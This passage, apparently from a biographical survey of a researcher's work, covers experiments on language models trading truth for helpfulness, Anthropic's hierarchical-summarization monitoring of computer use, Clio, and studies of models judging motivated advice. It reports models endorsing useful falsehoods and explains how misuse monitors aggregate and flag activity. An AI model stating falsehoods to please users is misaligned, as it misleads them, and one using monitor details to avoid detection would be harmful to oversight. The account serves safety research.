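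Several critics complain that CoALA names the parts of an agent without specifying how they work. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* objects that CoALA has no separate rules for updating semantic and episodic memory, although a fact should stand until better evidence replaces it and the memory of one conversation should usually fade. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) points out that Soar can turn the solution of a subproblem into a new rule, while CoALA prescribes no equivalent. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) adds that cognitive architectures rarely deal with security. That is a little unfair to CoALA, which advises designers to examine an agent's possible actions for the worst that could happen, though it offers no mechanism for enforcing limits.

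Griffiths himself co-wrote one of the critiques. In *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*, Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026) note that CoALA leaves open how to build an agent. They propose templates that specify what each model or tool does and where its output goes. One of their examples, an agent that recommends what to say in a difficult situation, draws on theories of how people choose their words. It lists advice, drafts messages, builds profiles of the audience and simulates their reactions. Human judges preferred its suggestions to those of simpler systems.

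The most detailed comparison with the older research is *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), which covers ten historical architectures, eight families of agent software and 42 other modern systems. It found that modern agents have many of the old mechanisms, often because designers reinvented them independently. This supports CoALA's premise that both kinds of system face the same problems, but it also suggests that designers can often solve them without studying Soar. The review argues that labels such as "memory" and "planning" hide how an agent runs. It also proposes testing five combinations of mechanisms that agents still lack, which is much closer to a testable claim than anything in CoALA. In one of them, an agent that can't decide what to do would open a separate subproblem and save the solution for reuse.

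### Honesty and helpfulness in language models

In early 2024 Sumers returned to the mushroom game with Ryan Liu, Griffiths and Dasgupta, his co-author from DeepMind. This time language models played the guide. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo from OpenAI, and two versions each of Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral, one from before and one from after training on human feedback.

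In the first experiment, each model chose one of 30 statements to make to a tourist, both with and without being asked to reason step by step first (chain-of-thought prompting). The researchers then estimated λ, the weight given to usefulness as opposed to truth. The estimate for people had been 0.55.

| Model | λ, answering directly | λ, reasoning first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
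| Llama 2 Chat (after feedback) | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Mixtral | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Mixtral Instruct (after feedback) | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.32 | 0.35 |

The evidence that reasoning raised λ is extremely strong for GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mixtral Instruct and both versions of Llama 2. The researchers read the Llama and Mixtral models' reasoning and found that it focused on helping the tourist, which may be why these models gave less weight to truth.

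A model's λ doesn't show how well it performs. Training on feedback improved both Llama 2 and Mixtral, but raised λ in Llama 2 and lowered it in Mixtral. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of human feedback, because the developers had trained the later versions on example conversations too.

In a second experiment, the model had to make a particular statement or stay silent, which forced it to choose between truth and helpfulness. A false statement such as "red is worth 1" might steer the tourist away from a bad blue mushroom. A true one such as "spots are worth 1" might lead the tourist to a spotted blue mushroom, which is worth −1 overall. Both models put helpfulness first before feedback training and were more balanced after it.

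The researchers also tried telling the models which value to favour, but this backfired with some of them. Mixtral Instruct became less truthful when told to be honest, and Llama 2 Chat became less helpful when told to be helpful. When GPT-4 Turbo reasoned first, it responded much as people do, though it remained more reluctant to say anything false.

The third experiment replaced mushrooms with houses in a new town and meals in a restaurant, and used only the OpenAI models. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' endorsements depended almost entirely on whether a statement was true. GPT-4 Turbo still endorsed some useful falsehoods when the researchers told it to value helpfulness.

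"True" in these experiments means consistent with the values in the prompt. The study therefore tests whether a model accurately reports the information in its prompt, which is narrower than testing whether it is honest. All seven models date from 2023, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the results are weak evidence of how current models behave.

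## Safety research at Anthropic, from 2024

Sumers joined Anthropic in 2024, probably between his thesis defence in April and early October. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths, 2024), submitted on 7 October, lists Anthropic as his affiliation.

In early 2025 Anthropic announced a Safeguards Research Team led by Mrinank Sharma, with Sumers among its nine other members. The team planned to work on making Claude harder to manipulate, automating the search for its weaknesses, and monitoring for misuse by people and misbehaviour by models. It belongs to a wider Safeguards group that also includes specialists in policy, enforcement and threat intelligence, according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025).

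That description of his job may be out of date. Sharma left the company in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026). As of June 2026, an online profile of Sumers listed his work as the safety of large language models.

### Hierarchical summarization

In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a desktop computer, for example by clicking buttons on websites. AI companies usually look for misuse with classifiers, models that label each interaction as harmful or harmless. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, published on 27 February 2025, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues explain why classifiers were not enough for this new ability.

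Their main example is a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A user who asks Claude to click a button may be running one, or may just be testing a website. Suppose a classifier gives each of a user's n interactions a score s between 0 and 1, and the company then calculates

violation rate = (number of interactions with s above a threshold) / n

If every click scores 0.02 and the threshold is 0.5, no clicks are flagged, whether there are ten or ten thousand. A threshold low enough to catch the fraud would also catch everyone who tests websites. The fraudster and the tester differ in the pattern across their clicks, which scores for individual clicks don't record. Classifiers also learn from examples of known harms, and nobody yet knew all the ways people might misuse a model that could operate a computer.

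Sumers and his team had a language model write summaries instead. In the first stage, the model reads one prompt and Claude's response, which together can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the fragments of text or image that a model processes). It summarizes the exchange in a few hundred tokens, covering what the user wanted, what happened in the real world, and details such as the languages used. The team hasn't published the summarizer's exact prompt, so that the system is harder to attack.

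These summaries are short enough for a model to read hundreds at once. In the second stage, the model usually reads those from a single user and writes a report on the user's different activities and the harm they might cause. The report cites representative interactions so that a person can check it. Reading the summaries together makes it easy to see patterns such as hundreds of clicks on the same advertisement.

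Staff can't read every report, so the model assigns a tier of harm, which staff use to decide what to review. The prompt defines several tiers, with examples of each, and tells the model to also flag plainly harmful activity that fits none of the examples. The system flagged attempts to buy materials for explosives, which its instructions had not specifically covered.

A human reviewer first reads the report on the user. If it seems to show a violation, the reviewer opens the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The random sample is useful because the model may have chosen the citations badly. If the reviewer confirms the violation, Anthropic can warn or ban the user.

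Sumers led the research and wrote the post. Raj Agarwal and Jasmine Deng built the system that runs the method on real traffic, and five colleagues in policy and enforcement designed the human review. Sumers also co-authored *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on models that screen Claude's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. Its contribution section doesn't list him under any particular task.

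### How well it works

Members of the Safeguards team compared summaries of single interactions with the originals, using both internal tests and real traffic. They rated whether each summary was accurate and whether it was complete, answering "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" or "No". Counting answers of "Mostly" or better, they judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough to decide whether there was harm, and 98% complete enough. These figures therefore include summaries with minor faults.

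At a 4% error rate, a user with 300 interactions would have about 12 seriously inaccurate summaries. Scattered errors would probably barely affect the overall report, but they would matter more if the model misread the same kind of task every time. The published percentages can't rule that out.

The reports on whole accounts are harder to check because they draw broader conclusions. Sumers and colleagues found them "highly reliable" in practice. They also compared the model's harm ratings with the reviewers' judgments to measure precision (the share of flagged accounts that were harmful) and recall (the share of harmful accounts the system flagged), but they give neither figure. Recall is especially hard to estimate because reviewers may never see a harmful account whose report looks innocent.

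The monitoring suggested that Anthropic's other protections were mostly working. Claude regularly refused to break the company's rules, and apart from activity by known testers, the worst behaviour the team saw was limited advertising spam on online marketplaces. Anthropic was evaluating its own new product in its first months, and Sumers and his co-authors call the method early research.

Some outside evidence came in August 2025, when *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* tested hierarchical summarization on an agent built with Claude 4 Sonnet. A monitor using the method caught more malicious tasks than one that judged the agent's actions and written reasoning without it. The improvement was larger with Claude 4 Sonnet as the monitor than with the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the method may work better as models improve.

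By February 2025, Anthropic was extending hierarchical summarization to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. By 2026, other researchers were using summaries to look for misbehaviour by AI agents themselves. In *Hodoscope* (2026), a model describes each of an agent's actions in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why. It leaves out the details of the particular program, so similar actions get nearly identical descriptions. This is close to Sumers's first stage, though one may not have led to the other.

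### Clio

Sumers was also one of 21 authors of the paper on Clio, Anthropic's system for studying how people use Claude. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) credits Alex Tamkin with leading the project and Miles McCain with building the full-scale system. It lists Sumers among the "other authors", whose contributions it doesn't itemize.

Clio works in several steps:

1. A model summarizes some aspect of each conversation, such as what the user asked for.
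2. Another model turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar requests end up close together, much as Uber's network did with sensor data.
3. A standard algorithm called k-means sorts the conversations into k groups. It places k centres among the points, assigns every conversation to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats.
4. A model gives each group a title and a description, then arranges the groups under broader headings.

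Processing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost an estimated $48.81. To test its accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on a similar set about harmful topics, partly because Claude had been evasive when generating those conversations.

Clio finds patterns across many users, whereas hierarchical summarization usually examines one user in depth. For example, Clio found many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together the accounts were a spam operation, and Anthropic removed them. A monitor that reads one account at a time could easily miss this. But Clio can't pick out a single extreme case, because it needs enough similar conversations to form a group.

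After launching computer use, Anthropic ran Clio to look for problems it had not foreseen. It also used Clio to find mistakes in its safety classifiers, which had been flagging job applicants' CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

### Privacy

When Anthropic uses Clio for general research, it tells the model that summarizes conversations to leave out private details. It discards groups of conversations that are too small or come from too few accounts, and a model then removes any group whose description still contains private information. Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final descriptions from 5,000 conversations. In *CLIOPATRA* (2026), outside researchers challenge how well these steps protect users.

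For safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum group size and the final check, and staff can trace results back to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorized people have access. Hierarchical summarization deals with individual accounts from the start. Its summaries have the same access restrictions as the original conversations, and only the Safeguards team uses the method.

These rules limit who sees the summaries, but not how much of people's activity a model reads. Like Uber's monitoring of drivers, the system has to examine many people who have done nothing wrong to find the few who have. Sumers and his co-authors argue that having staff read unflagged conversations would raise its own privacy concerns and be impractical at this scale. That is a good argument for using a model to choose what staff read, but it doesn't settle how much a company should monitor. Outsiders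 also can't easily check that staff follow the access rules.

### Continuing work with Princeton

Sumers has kept publishing with Griffiths's group. ML Anthology lists three papers they wrote together that appeared in 2025, with other co-authors.

The 2024 paper on metareasoning, which means reasoning about how much to reason, tried to stop language models from thinking at length about easy questions. The researchers scored each piece of written reasoning as

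reward = log P(answer | question, reasoning) − log P(answer | question) − γ × log(length)

The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the model's probability of giving the correct answer. The last term penalizes length, and γ sets how large the penalty is. For each question the model wrote four pieces of reasoning, and the researchers trained it on the highest-scoring one that led to the right answer.

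De Sabbata and colleagues tried this on three small models and compared it with STaR, an earlier method that rewards correct answers regardless of length. Accuracy was about the same, but the models wrote 20% to 27% fewer tokens. The savings were largest on easy questions. Mistral 7B averaged 32 tokens on these, compared with 98 under STaR, and 125 on hard ones, compared with 149.

The larger project concerns speakers who have something to gain, such as a salesperson on commission. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models take such motives into account. Addison Wu, Ryan Liu and Kerem Oktar contributed equally to the paper, and Sumers is the fourth of its five authors.

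They used the model of "vigilance" that Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths had developed at Princeton. It assumes that a speaker values the listener's action a at

λ × R_L(a) + (1 − λ) × R_S(a)

where R_L is the reward to the listener and R_S the reward to the speaker. Here λ measures the speaker's benevolence, not the weight on usefulness as in the mushroom games. Suppose a flat is worth −2 to a buyer and its sale is worth 5 to the person recommending it. With λ = 0.2 the total is 3.6, so the speaker recommends the flat. With λ = 0.9 it is −1.3, so the speaker doesn't. A sensible listener reasons backwards from this, and learns little from praise that a selfish speaker would have given anyway.

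The first experiment tested whether models distinguish advice from information that nobody meant to share. Two players estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow dots in pictures. The second player had harder pictures with the same correct answers, and saw either the first player's advice or, secretly, the first player's own estimate. Like people, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed their estimates less after seeing advice than after secretly seeing the first player's estimate. But when the researchers had the models reason step by step, they generally moved much further towards the first player's number than people did in both cases.

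In the second experiment, language models judged recommendations about finance, property and medicine from 16 kinds of speaker, which combined four relationships to the listener with four levels of payment. The researchers asked each model to rate its trust in the speaker, the strength of the incentive, and the quality of the recommended option. They then calculated the vigilance model's prediction from the first two ratings and correlated it with the third.

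The leading models without built-in reasoning did well, with correlations from 0.79 to 0.91. Their judgments correlated even more strongly with people's, at 0.92 or above. Reasoning models did worse, with OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini scoring about 0.7 and DeepSeek-R1 averaging 0.33. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.79 when the recommendation was addressed to the model itself, but −0.14 when the model was advising a user.

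The third experiment used 300 real sponsorship segments from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed, and the correlations nearly vanished. Adding a sentence that asked the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives helped somewhat. The table gives averages over four ways of prompting each model.

| Model | Simple scenarios | YouTube | YouTube with reminder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
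| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Wu and colleagues suggest that the extra material in real advertisements distracts the models. In support of this, correlations were generally higher for the shortest quarter of the transcripts than for the longest.

The low figures show that a model's opinion of a product didn't follow from its own ratings of the channel's trustworthiness and incentives. They don't show that the models believed the advertisements. The language model may have been responding to something the vigilance model leaves out, such as signs in the transcript that the speaker knew the product well. Every channel was also advertising for a sponsor, so incentives probably varied less than in the scenarios, which alone would tend to lower the correlation.

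All of these models are now old. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) compared people's ratings of four kinds of motive with those of newer models, including four versions of Claude. The newer models still gave too much weight to good motives and too little to bad ones. The task was different, so this doesn't show how they would handle a sales pitch, but it suggests that they still misjudge people's motives.
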